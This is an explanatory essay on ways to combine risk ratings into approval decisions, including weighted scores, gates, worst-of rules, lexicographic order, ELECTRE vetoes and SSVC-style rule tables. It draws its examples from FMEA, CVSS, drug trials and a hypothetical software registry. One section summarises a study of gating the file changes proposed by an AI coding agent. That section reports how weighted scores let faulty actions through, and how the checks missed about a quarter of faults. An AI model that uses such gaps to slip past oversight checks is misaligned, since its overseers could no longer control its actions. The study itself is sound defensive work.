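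Barsalou's example shows what this can mean for safety. Severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2 give 120, and so do severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10. The first failure threatens life, although the engineers have an excellent way of detecting it. The second is one that customers would hardly notice. (The table that the car industry introduced in 2019 as an alternative gives the first high priority and the second low priority.)

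Wheeler calls the risk priority number "utter and complete nonsense". He proposes writing the three ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, so that sorting the codes ranks failures by severity before anything else. One reader objected that this would rank 811 above 799. The objection is reasonable, because the second failure is almost as severe, far more common and harder to detect. Another reader said that textbooks already require engineers to deal with very severe failures whatever their number. If so, the number is less harmful than Wheeler suggests, but only because a separate rule overrides it in the worst cases. Wheeler thinks listing and rating the failures is worthwhile at the design stage, as long as nobody multiplies the ratings.

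### A formula tested against its experts

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3 of its basic formula takes eight inputs, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet and whether the attack exposes confidential data. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes how the formula was developed. Members of the group that maintains CVSS sorted a set of real flaws into five severity levels, each with a target range of scores. They hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each flaw in its range. The mathematicians couldn't do this exactly, so the specification allows for misses of up to 0.5 points.

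The formula combines a product and a sum. If an attack affects only resources under the same security authority as the flawed software, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

- exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

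Each input is a number assigned to a verbal level. An attack over the internet counts as 0.85 and one that requires physical access as 0.2, while a total loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability counts as 0.56. When an attack can reach beyond the security authority responsible for the vulnerable component, the formula is more complicated and includes a term raised to the 15th power.

Critics objected that the specification doesn't justify the numbers or the equation. The inputs are ordinal, and the formula converts them into numbers that it adds and multiplies. In a 2021 article, Jonathan Spring and others compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". Spring also co-wrote the NIST report, which also describes such mathematics as invalid in most cases.

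The formula also gives different kinds of harm the same score. An easy attack over the internet that needs no privileges and no action by a user scores 7.5 whether it exposes all the confidential data, lets the attacker change all the data, or shuts the service down completely. These three combinations account for about 12% of the 73,446 vulnerabilities from the US national database that Mell and colleagues counted. A hospital would probably treat a leak of patient records differently from a crash, although CVSS offers separate adjustments for a particular user's circumstances.

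Mell and colleagues tested whether the formula at least reproduces the opinions of the experts behind it. They took the 66 most common combinations of inputs, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the database. Twelve members of the CVSS group compared these in pairs, judging whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe. They were supposed to rely on their own opinions rather than on existing scores.

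A voting procedure then merged the twelve sets of judgements. It started with the pairs on which the experts agreed most and dropped any later judgement that contradicted an earlier one, which happened for 130 of 2,145 pairs. This produced an ordered list of 16 groups, each containing combinations of equal severity. The researchers then looked for scores that fit this list and were as close as possible to those of CVSS.

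The CVSS scores would have to move by 0.13 points on average to agree with the merged opinion, and none by more than 0.40. The formula put 65 of the 66 combinations in the right severity band. The exception scored 6.8 ("medium") when it should have scored about 7.2 ("high"). Mell and colleagues conclude that people can use the formula to rank vulnerabilities even if nobody can explain why it has its particular form.

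This is good evidence that a formula without a theoretical justification can imitate a group of experts, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the experts came from the group that maintains CVSS and nobody compared the scores with the damage the vulnerabilities actually caused. On average, any two experts disagreed on about 22% of the pairs, and they ranked 14% of the pairs in opposite orders. One expert repeated the exercise and contradicted their first answers on 28% of the pairs.

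The test also left out 2,430 rarer combinations with a score above zero. Covering those is the main reason for having a formula at all, since the experts could simply have listed their answers for the 66 common ones. (Version 4 of CVSS relies on a table instead.)

### The evidence for simple scores

Scores have a good record against the usual alternative, an expert who looks at the whole case and decides. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well.

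Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showing that the weights often hardly matter as long as each dimension counts in the right direction. In one of his examples, people predicted graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Putting the ten pieces on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that statistically fitted weights achieved on new students.

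One reason is that a formula, unlike experts, is consistent. Another is that two weighted sums of the same measurements usually rank most cases similarly if the measurements tend to rise and fall together, so eliciting exact weights seems not worth the trouble for ordinary cases. But three of the registry's four example profiles have a 3 on one dimension and a 0 on the others, and the weights matter most in cases like these.

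The studies compared scores with unaided judgement, not with gates or rule tables, which are just as consistent as scores. They also measured accuracy across many cases, so a score could do very well while getting one rare and disastrous case wrong. In Meehl's own famous example, a formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema on most Friday evenings, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it.

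For the registry, this evidence supports using a score to sort thousands of unremarkable components, especially if the alternative is a tired reviewer's impression, but it doesn't justify letting good documentation offset stolen passwords.

### Applicants who know the weights

Unlike the students in Dawes's example, software developers would try to influence their scores. Suppose a developer submits the component (3,0,2), which scores 40 under the points table above, and the registry holds it. A score below 30 would get it approved with restricted access, so the developer needs to cut more than 10 points. Fixing the bad behaviour, from level 2 to level 1, would cut 15 points but take a month. Reducing access from 3 to 2 would cut 12 points and take only an afternoon, because the developer can split the component into two packages that each request half of the permissions. The score falls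 to 28, but anyone who installs both packages faces the same risk as before.

A developer who chooses the easiest way to improve its score can still make users safer, provided that it really gives up some of the access, the registry's weights are right, and a lower level means a lower risk. Under those conditions, a weighted score has an advantage over a rule that demands a particular fix, because the developer can reduce the risk with the least effort.

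Attackers can exploit the same weakness. A component with the profile (2,2,1) scores 25 and gets only restricted access. If the attacker buys a respected developer's account, reviewers will find nothing wrong with the component's origin. Its profile becomes (2,0,1), which scores 13, low enough for full approval. Keeping the weights secret would slow attackers down, but they can still learn about them by submitting slightly different components and comparing the decisions. A better precaution is to work out how an attacker could most easily lower each level before setting the weights, and to give little weight to improvements that are easy to fake.

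## When should one bad result be enough to refuse?

The developer who split a package in two avoided the hold because the weighted score let a small cut in access make up for bad behaviour. An approval body can prevent this with a gate, a requirement whose failure no other result can offset. The worst-of rule, lexicographic order and the veto in the ELECTRE methods also limit how far good results can make up for bad ones, each in a different way.

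### Gates

To check whether a gate is justified, the registry only has to consider the profile that fails the gate and has level 0 on everything else. For the gate "refuse if B is 3", that profile is (0,0,3). The registry refuses this profile, so by monotonicity it also refuses every other profile with level 3 on behaviour. As long as the reviewers report the levels correctly, this gate never refuses a component that the registry should have approved.

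A gate that refuses every component with level 3 on access fails the same test, because the registry restricts (3,0,0) rather than refusing it. But a failed gate can lead to something milder than refusal. Suppose the registry refuses a component if B is 3, holds it if O is 3, restricts it if A is 3, and otherwise approves it. If a component fails more than one gate, the registry applies the strictest outcome. These three gates give all four example profiles the required action. They need no weights and work on ordinal scales.

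However, the gates also approve (2,2,2), which is fairly bad on every dimension. The registry could tighten the limits, but it would then act against (2,0,0) as well. Each gate checks only one dimension, so if (2,1,1) and (1,2,1) both pass, (2,2,1) must pass too, because each of its levels has already passed in one of the other two profiles. No set of gates can therefore accept either of two moderate problems alone but reject them together.

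### The worst-of rule

Rating a candidate by its worst dimension is equivalent to applying a set of gates for each rating, with the same limit on every dimension. For example, a candidate gets a rating of 1 or better if its level on every dimension is 1 or lower.

This rule fails on the registry's levels because it gives the profiles (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3) the same rating of 3, although they require three different actions. It would work better if the reviewers first replaced each level with the action it would require by itself, and the registry then took the strictest action, but that is equivalent to the three gates above.

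The rule also gives (3,0,0) and (3,3,3) the same rating. This does no harm if the registry would refuse both anyway, but a developer who fixes two of the three problems in (3,3,3) gets no credit. Similarly, (2,0,0) and (2,2,2) get the same rating, so the rule, like gates, doesn't account for an accumulation of moderate risks.

The European Union classifies lakes and rivers using a worst-of rule known as "one-out, all-out". Its Water Framework Directive has five classes (high, good, moderate, poor and bad), and member states must restore any lake or river rated moderate or worse. Under the official guidance, the group of organisms in the worst condition determines the class. The rule is a precaution, based on the reasoning that if one part of an ecosystem is impaired, something is probably wrong with the whole.

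*Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015) tested the worst-of rule on ten Polish lakes, using five groups of organisms that included floating algae, water plants and fish. The researchers simulated 10,000 new samples for each group in each lake to see how often measurement error would put the lake in the wrong class. Under the worst-of rule, the errors tended to put lakes in too bad a class, and measurement uncertainty increased this kind of error more than when they averaged the groups.

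Suppose that a lake's rating is the worst of the ratings for its five groups, and that all five are really in good condition. Each assessment independently has a 10% chance of coming out one class too bad and a 10% chance of coming out one class too good. The lake then has a 41% chance of being rated too bad, because a single error in that direction is enough, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rated too good, because all five assessments would have to come out too good.

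Averaging avoids this bias but can hide a bad result. Moe and colleagues tested one average that counts "high" as 1 and "bad" as 5. If four groups are rated "high" and the fish are rated "bad", the average is 1.8, which rounds to 2, or "good", so nobody has to restore the lake. Moe and colleagues acknowledge that averages are more likely to leave the most sensitive group unprotected, but they still recommend that the EU consider alternatives to the worst-of rule because unnecessary restoration can waste a lot of money.

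### Lexicographic order

*Lexicographic order* compares profiles the way a dictionary compares words. The registry would rank the dimensions by importance, say behaviour, then origin, then access. Of two components, the one with the worse behaviour counts as worse, whatever their other levels are. Origin matters only if their behaviour is equal, and access only if their origin is equal too. Wheeler's three-digit code for product failures is an example, with severity as the first digit.

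This rule prevents any other result from offsetting bad behaviour, but it also lets a trivial difference in behaviour outweigh everything else. For example, the profile (0,0,1), which might reflect a single unexplained network request, counts as worse than (3,3,0), which has sweeping access and an author nobody can identify.

No choice of cut-offs can turn the order into approval decisions that give the registry's four example profiles their required actions. Whichever dimension comes first, (1,1,1) has level 1 on it, while two of the three profiles with a single serious problem have level 0, so the order treats (1,1,1) as worse than those two. Any cut-off that approves (1,1,1), as the registry requires, would therefore also wrongly approve the other two.

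A weighted score can reproduce lexicographic order exactly if the weights are unequal enough. On levels from 0 to 3, with behaviour first and access last, the conditions are:

- w_A > 0
- w_O > 3·w_A
- w_B > 3·(w_O + w_A)

Each weight must exceed three times the sum of all the less important weights. If two profiles differ on behaviour, they differ by at least one level, which adds at least w_B to the higher one's score. The less important dimensions can offset at most three levels each, or 3·(w_O + w_A) in total, which is less than w_B. The condition is also necessary, because (0,0,1) has to score higher than (3,3,0).

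The smallest whole-number weights that satisfy these conditions are 1 for access, 4 for origin and 16 for behaviour. With ten dimensions, the largest weight must be at least 262,144 times the smallest. Someone who picks moderate weights because they consider behaviour "most important" is therefore far from giving it priority over everything else. The registry might use lexicographic order to decide which held components its staff examine first, since a strange order in a queue does much less harm than a wrong approval.

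### The ELECTRE veto

ELECTRE is the family of methods that began with Bernard Roy's 1968 paper. Its sorting versions compare each candidate with a reference profile that marks the boundary of a category. According to Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, the candidate must be at least as good as the reference on a sufficiently important set of dimensions and not unacceptably worse on any dimension.

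In the simplest version, with higher levels being worse, a candidate x passes against a reference profile p if

- the weights of the dimensions with xᵢ ≤ pᵢ add up to at least λ, and
- xᵢ − pᵢ ≤ vᵢ for every dimension i.

The weights add up to 1. The cutting level λ usually lies between 0.5 and 1. The *veto threshold* vᵢ is the largest shortfall on dimension i that the weights can override.

Suppose the registry uses this method to decide which components get full approval. The reference profile is (1,1,1), the weights are 0.2 for access, 0.3 for origin and 0.5 for behaviour, λ is 0.6, and the veto threshold is one level on every dimension.

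| Profile (A,O,B) | No worse than the reference on | Weight in favour | More than one level worse | Full approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | A, O, B | 1.0 | Nowhere | Yes |
| (2,0,0) | O, B | 0.8 | Nowhere | Yes |
| (2,2,0) | B | 0.5 | Nowhere | No, too little weight |
| (3,0,0) | O, B | 0.8 | On access | No, veto |
| (0,3,0) | A, B | 0.7 | On origin | No, veto |
| (0,0,3) | A, O | 0.5 | On behaviour | No, on both grounds |

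Without the veto, the registry would fully approve components scoring (3,0,0) or (0,3,0), because their two good results outweigh the bad one. Because the reference profile is fixed, the veto works like a gate that denies full approval to any component with a 3 on any dimension.

Unlike the weights in a weighted score, these weights count as votes. Behaviour therefore contributes 0.5 whether its level is 0 or 1, and an excellent result adds no more than an adequate one.

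Rules of this kind don't necessarily protect against a single bad result. da Rocha and Costa call their version of ELECTRE "totally non-compensatory", but their hotel example uses no veto. One guest gives the hotel the lowest possible mark for cleanliness, which carries about 16% of the total weight. The marks that carry the other 84% are enough, at a cutting level of 0.7, for the hotel to be rated "poor" instead of "very poor". The rating would be the same however serious the problem that the cleanliness criterion measured.

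More elaborate versions phase in the veto. Bouyssou and colleagues work through an example with three equally weighted criteria, marked from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The reference profile is (8,7,5) and the cutting level is 0.6. A shortfall of up to 1 mark doesn't matter, but a shortfall of 2 or more removes that criterion's support. The objection to the candidate is 0 at a shortfall of 2 and rises to 1 at a shortfall of 4.

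A candidate with marks of (7,6,2) has the support of the first two criteria, or 2/3. Its shortfall of 3 on the last criterion produces an objection of 0.5. The method ignores objections smaller than the support, so the candidate passes. With marks of (7,6,1.5), the shortfall is 3.5 and the objection rises to 0.75. This is larger than the support, so the method multiplies the support by (1 − 0.75)/(1 − 2/3) = 0.75, which reduces it to 0.5, and the candidate fails. The veto can therefore affect the decision even when the shortfall is below the official veto threshold, which is 4 in this example.

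The thresholds and weights can make the method hard to follow, but its decisions may be simple to describe. In the registry's case, a component gets full approval exactly when it is no worse on any dimension than (2,1,1), or no worse on any dimension than (1,2,1). Bouyssou and colleagues find that twelve barely acceptable profiles, in marks and half-marks, determine all the decisions in their example, which also has a second reference profile. A set of gates has only one such barely acceptable profile, made up of the worst permitted level on each dimension. Having several allows the ELECTRE rule to accept (2,1,1) and (1,2,1) but not (2,2,1).

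### When a weighted score acts like a set of gates

A weighted score can behave exactly like a set of gates if its cut-off is low enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) shows when this happens for checks that either raise an alarm or don't. The paper is about when an AI agent may carry out a consequential action, but the result is purely mathematical.

Let mᵢ be 1 if check i raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The gates refuse a case if any mᵢ is 1. The weighted score refuses it if the sum of wᵢ·mᵢ is at least τ, where the weights wᵢ and the cut-off τ are positive. Suppose that for each check there is a case in which it alone raises an alarm. Then the two rules give the same decision in every case if and only if τ is no higher than the smallest weight.

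- Suppose that τ is no higher than the smallest weight. A case with no alarms scores 0, so both rules admit it. A case with at least one alarm scores at least the smallest weight, so both rules refuse it.
- Suppose instead that τ is higher than some weight wⱼ. In the case where only check j raises an alarm, the score is wⱼ, which is below τ. The score admits this case and the gates refuse it.

The "only if" part requires the assumption that each check is sometimes the only one to raise an alarm. If a check with a small weight raised an alarm only when a check with a large weight also did, the cut-off could be above the small weight without causing any disagreement.

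Zabolotnii illustrates the result with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a cut-off of 0.6, taken from a worked example in an evaluation-tool vendor's documentation. No single alarm reaches 0.6, and neither do the two smaller weights together (0.55). Of the seven combinations with at least one alarm, only three lead to refusal. With a cut-off of 0.25, all seven would.

In the company's own example, the inputs are probabilities. A message with an 85% probability of asking for someone's login details scores about 0.38 if nothing else is suspicious, so it isn't quarantined. Another guide from the same company gives each hazard its own threshold.

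Zabolotnii argues that compensation means something different in safety than in shopping. A buyer who accepts a smaller kitchen for a bigger garden is expressing a preference, whereas a safety score that lets a satisfied condition make up for a violated one allows the violation. This is a good argument against compensation between conditions that are each necessary, but anyone who relies on it still has to show that each condition is necessary.

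### What the study found

Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 constructed cases in which an AI coding agent proposed a change to a file. Half of the cases (87) contained a fault. The correct response was to block 63 of these and send the other 24 to a human reviewer.

| Rule | Admitted, should have been blocked | Admitted, should have gone to a reviewer | Sound cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 0 of 63 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 87 |
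| Score with the example weights and cut-off | 56 of 63 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 87 |
| Score retuned in hindsight | 0 of 63 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 87 |

The retuned score made the same decision as the gates on every case, including the two mistaken refusals. Zabolotnii tested 114 combinations, using the three weights in every order with 19 cut-offs. Thirty combinations matched the gates on every case, and agreement ended at a cut-off of 0.25, as the theorem predicts. The study is therefore evidence against one badly chosen cut-off and doesn't show that gates are better than scores in general.

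The zeros in the table also make the gates look better than they are. Zabolotnii designed both the gates and the cases, and he improved one of the checks after the gates missed 7 of the 24 review cases in a first run. For a fairer test, he had an AI model from another company write 124 new cases without seeing the gates or the earlier cases. Of the 79 faulty cases in this new set, the gates and the retuned score admitted the same 35, and the example score admitted 78.

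He then examined the 35 cases individually. He set aside 17 that the checks were not designed to catch and attributed two more to errors in the test set-up. That left 16 of the 62 faulty cases (26%) that the checks should have caught but didn't. Neither rule helps with a fault that no check detects, so an approval body whose checks miss a quarter of the faults may gain more from improving the checks than from changing how it combines them.

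All the cases were synthetic and covered only one kind of task, so the percentages don't predict how often the rules would fail in use. Nobody else can rerun the original comparison, because the code for the gates is private. The study also didn't measure the consequences of mistaken refusals. Zabolotnii describes it as a study of mechanisms and says it doesn't establish safety in practice.

### Graded levels

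With levels from 0 to 3, lowering the cut-off no longer solves the problem. Suppose the registry wants to refuse any component with a 3 but admit one rated (2,2,2). No weighted sum of the raw levels with positive weights can do this.

To refuse (3,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,3), the registry needs 3·w_A, 3·w_O and 3·w_B each to be at least τ. Adding these inequalities and dividing by 3 gives w_A + w_O + w_B ≥ τ. The left-hand side is the score of (1,1,1), so the registry would have to refuse even the component with three slight concerns. It would also have to refuse (2,2,2), which scores twice as much.

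The problem is the even spacing of the levels. If the registry gives levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 the values 0, 1, 2 and 7, weights the dimensions equally and refuses any total of 7 or more, a single 3 is enough for refusal. The highest total without a 3 is 6, for the profile (2,2,2), so every profile without a 3 passes and the score leads to the same decisions as the gates.

Suppose level 0 adds no points to a score. The score then reproduces the gate "refuse if any level is 3" if the cut-off is above the total for a 2 on every dimension and no higher than the fewest points that a 3 adds on any dimension. Yes/no signals are a special case in which every permitted result adds 0 points, so any positive cut-off up to the smallest weight works.

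The points table in the previous section contained such a gate, because level 3 on behaviour adds 50 points and refusal starts at 50. Gates hidden in a points total are easy to break. If the registry adds a fourth dimension and keeps the values 0, 1, 2 and 7, (2,2,2,2) totals 8 and is refused, although no single level is serious enough for refusal. With ten dimensions and whole-number values, level 3 would have to be worth at least 21. A separate gate on behaviour keeps working however many dimensions the registry adds, and when the registry refuses a component, the record shows which condition failed.

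But the score can also refuse both any single extreme result and the worst combination of moderate ones while still admitting (2,2,1), which gates cannot do. To achieve this, the registry would lower the cut-off from 7 to 6, which refuses (2,2,2) and changes no other decision.

### How false refusals add up

The argument for gates so far depends on the reported levels being correct. But real checks are sometimes wrong, and the more of them a candidate has to pass, the more likely it is to fail one by mistake.

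Suppose a candidate must pass every gate, each gate wrongly refuses 5% of sound candidates, and the errors are independent. The approval body would then refuse about 14% of sound candidates with three gates, 40% with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 64% with twenty. To keep the total at 5% with ten gates, each gate could wrongly refuse only about 0.5%.

Whether another gate is worth having depends on what it adds to the existing ones. As before, letting a harmful component through is a loss of 100 and refusing a useful one is a loss of 10. If 1% of components are harmful and a new gate refuses an extra 5% of the useful ones, those refusals add an average loss of about 0.5 per component submitted. To make up for that, the gate must catch about half of all harmful components that are submitted, counting only those the other gates would have missed. If 10% of components are harmful, it only has to catch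 about 4.5% of them. So a gate that is clearly justified when the levels are accurate can still do more harm than good when the check is unreliable and harmful components are rare.

Drug regulators face the same problem. A clinical trial measures one or more *endpoints*, such as pain or survival, and for some diseases a drug must improve two or more of them to count as effective. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives migraine as an example. Under one approach, a migraine drug counts as effective only if it increases both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light.

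A trial's *power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the drug has that effect. A trial with 80% power on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both, so an effective drug would fail 36% of the time. The guidance suggests raising the power on each endpoint to about 90%, which brings the chance of succeeding on both to at least 80% but requires more patients.

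The loss is smaller if the endpoints tend to succeed or fail together. Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues (2007), in *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, calculated the chance of success on all required endpoints when the power on each is 80%:

| Correlation between endpoints | Two required | Three required | Four required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 55% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 61% | 56% |
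| 0.8 | 73% | 69% | 66% |

Offen and colleagues wrote for a team sponsored by the American pharmaceutical industry's trade association, which has an interest in easier approvals, but their calculation is standard. With three endpoints and a correlation of 0.2, a trial that needs 100 patients per group for one endpoint needs 146 per group to restore overall power to 80%. They list migraine, osteoarthritis, acne and glaucoma among the conditions for which regulators have required three or more endpoints. Vaccines often need ten or more, partly because a vaccine may have to work against several strains.

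### Why not loosen every gate?

If ten gates refuse too many sound candidates, one remedy is to make each gate more lenient. Offen and colleagues wanted regulators to consider modest adjustments like this when several endpoints are really necessary. Trials normally allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit on an endpoint, and the proposal would raise that chance somewhat for each one.

The FDA rejects looser tests because they could make it hard to tell whether the drug affects each aspect of the disease that matters. Offen and colleagues' own calculations show the risk. If a drug has no effect on either of two independent endpoints, the chance that it passes both tests by luck is only 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600. But if it works extremely well on one endpoint and not at all on the other, it is sure to pass the first test, so the only protection is the second, which it has a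 2.5% chance of passing.

So the dispute partly depends on how often a drug is excellent in one respect and useless in another. This may be rare for many drugs, which would make a modest adjustment fairly harmless. An adjustment is riskier for the registry, because an attacker can give a password stealer narrow permissions and flawless documentation, leaving only the behaviour gate to stop it. Having nine other gates therefore doesn't justify making that one more lenient.

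### Reducing false refusals

A better way to reduce false refusals is to have fewer gates. Offen and colleagues mainly recommend this, and their tests for a required endpoint also work for gates. The required endpoints should be equally important, so that swapping the results of two of them wouldn't change the conclusion, and each should have a clear clinical reason for being required. Experts' inability to choose among them doesn't count as a reason. Similarly, if the registry can't name a component it would refuse for failing a particular gate alone, it should remove that gate and use the result in some other way.

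Some medical trials require improvement on certain measures but allow some failures on others. In one scoring system for rheumatoid arthritis, a patient counts as responding to treatment only if two specified aspects of the disease improve, along with at least three of five others. A lack of improvement in either of the first two is therefore enough to rule out a response.

Another way to have fewer gates is to merge several outcomes into one endpoint, such as "heart attack, stroke or death". In its guidance, the FDA warns that this can bring back the problem that gates were meant to solve, because a drug may reduce the combined number of events mainly by preventing the least serious ones, and could even increase the most serious ones. The FDA therefore asks for results for each component as well.

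The approval body can also retest candidates that fail a gate and refuse them only if they fail again. If the errors are independent, retesting cuts false refusals at each gate from 5% to 0.25%, and ten gates together wrongly refuse only 2.5% of sound candidates. But it also lets more harmful candidates through. A check that catches 90% of them with one test catches only 81% when they must fail twice.

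Retesting doesn't help if the same mistake happens every time. In Zabolotnii's study, both of the sound cases that were refused contained harmless text that the check mistook for a secret, and running the check again would have produced the same refusals. The approval body then needs a different test or a person to review the case.

Who decides on the retest also matters. If a developer may resubmit an unchanged harmful component without limit, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing the check, the component has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts. The registry should therefore record earlier failures and count them.

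The registry can review a component that fails a gate instead of refusing it. Suppose a review costs 1 and always recognises a sound component. If the gate wrongly stops 40% of sound components, reviewing them costs an average of 0.4 per sound component, compared with 4 for refusing them. This makes strict gates much easier to justify.

It depends on having enough reviewers, though. If 10,000 sound components arrive each week, ten such gates send about 4,000 of them to a person, and a tired reviewer may start approving everything. Zabolotnii's proposed rules require the system to wait or stop, rather than approve automatically, if no qualified reviewer is available in time. Waiting is fairly harmless for a software component that nobody needs urgently but, as Zabolotnii acknowledges, it can be dangerous for a medical treatment. An approval body that relies on reviews should therefore estimate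 how many its gates will trigger before it introduces them.

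## How is a rule table built and checked?

Gates cannot accept two moderate problems separately and reject them together, and a weighted score cannot make access matter more when a component misbehaves. A rule table can do both, because the registry chooses the outcome for each profile directly. The quickest way to write one is as a list of rules that reviewers read from the top, stopping at the first rule that applies:

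| Order | Condition | Outcome | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B is 2 or 3 | Refuse | 32 |
| 2 | Otherwise, O is 2 or 3 | Hold until verified | 16 |
| 3 | Otherwise, A is 2 or 3 | Approve with restricted access | 8 |
| 4 | Otherwise | Approve | 8 |

The four example profiles all get their required actions. But those four judgements fixed only 26 of the 64 outcomes, so the rules also settle the other 38. For instance, the registry now refuses (0,0,2), a component with fairly bad behaviour and no other problem, and it should check that it intends this.

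So far, the table gives the same outcomes as three gates that each allow levels up to 1, with the strictest outcome applying. By changing individual rows, the registry can produce outcomes that gates can't. Suppose it decides that fairly broad access is acceptable when nothing else is wrong, so it approves (2,0,0) but still restricts (2,1,0). No set of gates could approve both (2,0,0) and (1,1,0) but restrict (2,1,0).

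### Four checks

A computer can expand the rules into 64 rows and check them for mistakes almost instantly.

Every profile needs an outcome. The final "otherwise" guarantees this, but it also approves any profile that someone forgot to cover. If somebody accidentally deleted the rule about access, the registry would approve (3,0,0) without warning. Writing the last rule as "A, O and B are all 0 or 1" is safer, because after the same accident the check would report eight profiles with no outcome.

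No profile should get two conflicting outcomes. Here the reading order prevents that. Thirty-two profiles meet at least two of the first three conditions, and without the reading order, (0,2,2) would get both a hold and a refusal.

The table should also be monotonic. Checking this takes 144 comparisons, each raising one level by one step. These cover all 936 pairs in which one profile dominates the other, because any larger change is a chain of such steps. If someone swapped the first two rules, putting origin before behaviour, the registry would still refuse (0,0,2) but only hold (0,2,2). The developer of a misbehaving component could then get a milder outcome by concealing who wrote it. This mistake shows up in 8 of the 144 comparisons.

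Finally, no dimension should be *idle*, meaning that its level never affects the outcome. A dimension isn't idle if two profiles that differ only on that dimension get different outcomes. For access, (1,0,0) and (2,0,0) are such a pair, and the other two dimensions have such pairs too. But the table never distinguishes level 0 from level 1, or level 2 from level 3. Unless the registry needs the finer levels for something else, reviewers could answer one yes/no question for each of the three dimensions instead, which would reduce the table from 64 rows to eight.

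These checks catch slips, but they can't show that the registry has chosen the right outcomes. A table that refused every component would pass all of them except the one for idle dimensions.

### How the table grows

Each extra dimension of four levels multiplies the number of rows by four. Three dimensions give 64 rows, four give 256, five give 1,024 and six give 4,096. If someone spends a minute on each row, 64 rows take about an hour and 4,096 take about 68 hours.

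Rules read in order are much quicker to write, since seven of them could cover six dimensions. But the registry still has to accept all 4,096 outcomes, and a bad one may go unnoticed until a component with that profile arrives.

Fewer levels help a lot. Six yes/no dimensions give 64 rows, the same as three dimensions of four levels. Another remedy is to combine two related dimensions in a small table of their own and use only the result in the main one. CERT/CC's *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points* describes this for software flaws, where several sources may have information on whether attackers are likely to exploit a flaw. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University.)

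### Why SSVC produces decisions

That guide belongs to Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a set of rule tables for deciding how urgently to deal with a software flaw. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created the system in 2019 with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. Like the registry's tables, SSVC's take levels as inputs and give an action as the output, though they set priorities rather than approve products.

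In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed SSVC as an alternative to CVSS severity scores. They complained that the CVSS standard gives no clear advice on what to do about a flaw with a given score, although some organisations convert the scores straight into decisions. They argued that producing the decision itself would be more useful. The decision also depends on who is making it, since a company that writes a patch has different choices from a hospital that has to install it.

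They also worried about false precision. The recommended line between "high" and "critical" is 9.0, and CVSS scores are meant to be accurate to within 0.5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, they wrote, a flaw that scores 8.9 has a 60% chance of being high and a 40% chance of being critical. This is a fair criticism of cut-offs, but a table doesn't remove the uncertainty. An analyst who isn't sure whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw can't be sure which row applies.

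For version 2, *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) sets out six requirements. The outputs should be decisions, different groups should be able to get different recommendations, the inputs should be qualitative, the outputs should be qualitative too, the reasons for the method should be open to inspection, and an interested non-expert should be able to follow an explanation of each result. The report compares several methods, including CVSS, regression and neural networks, and only decision trees met all six requirements. That isn't strong evidence for trees, because requiring qualitative inputs and outputs excludes most numerical methods. The report acknowledges that the comparison was opportunistic and aimed to find an adequate method rather than the best one.

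A decision tree here is a drawing of a rule table, with one question at each fork. CERT/CC points out that changing the order of the questions doesn't change the outcome for any profile. Swapping rules in the registry's list, by contrast, does change outcomes. SSVC has used the term "decision table" since release v2025.9. CERT/CC's *Use "Decision Table" Instead of "Decision Tree"* explains that people confused SSVC's trees with the ones that machine-learning programs fit to data.

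### CISA's table and its labels

CISA (2022) published a table for flaws that affect American governments and critical infrastructure. It has four dimensions, which SSVC calls *decision points*:

- exploitation: none, a public demonstration of how to exploit the flaw (a *proof of concept*), or active attacks;
- automatable: whether attackers can reliably automate the steps up to and including exploitation;
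- technical impact: partial or total control of the vulnerable software;
- mission and well-being: low, medium or high, depending on how essential the software is and how much harm people could suffer.

The last dimension comes from a separate nine-cell table that combines three levels of importance to the organisation's mission with three levels of harm to the public. This step reduces the main table from 108 rows to 36.

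Each row leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means no action is needed beyond normal updates, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" involves supervisors and a faster repair, and "Act" involves the organisation's leaders and a repair as soon as possible. Eighteen rows lead to Track, four to Track*, ten to Attend and four to Act.

The table is monotonic, and each of its four dimensions can change the outcome. CISA also asks analysts to record whether a fix is available and how hard it is to apply. This information never changes the outcome, but whoever carries out the repair needs it.

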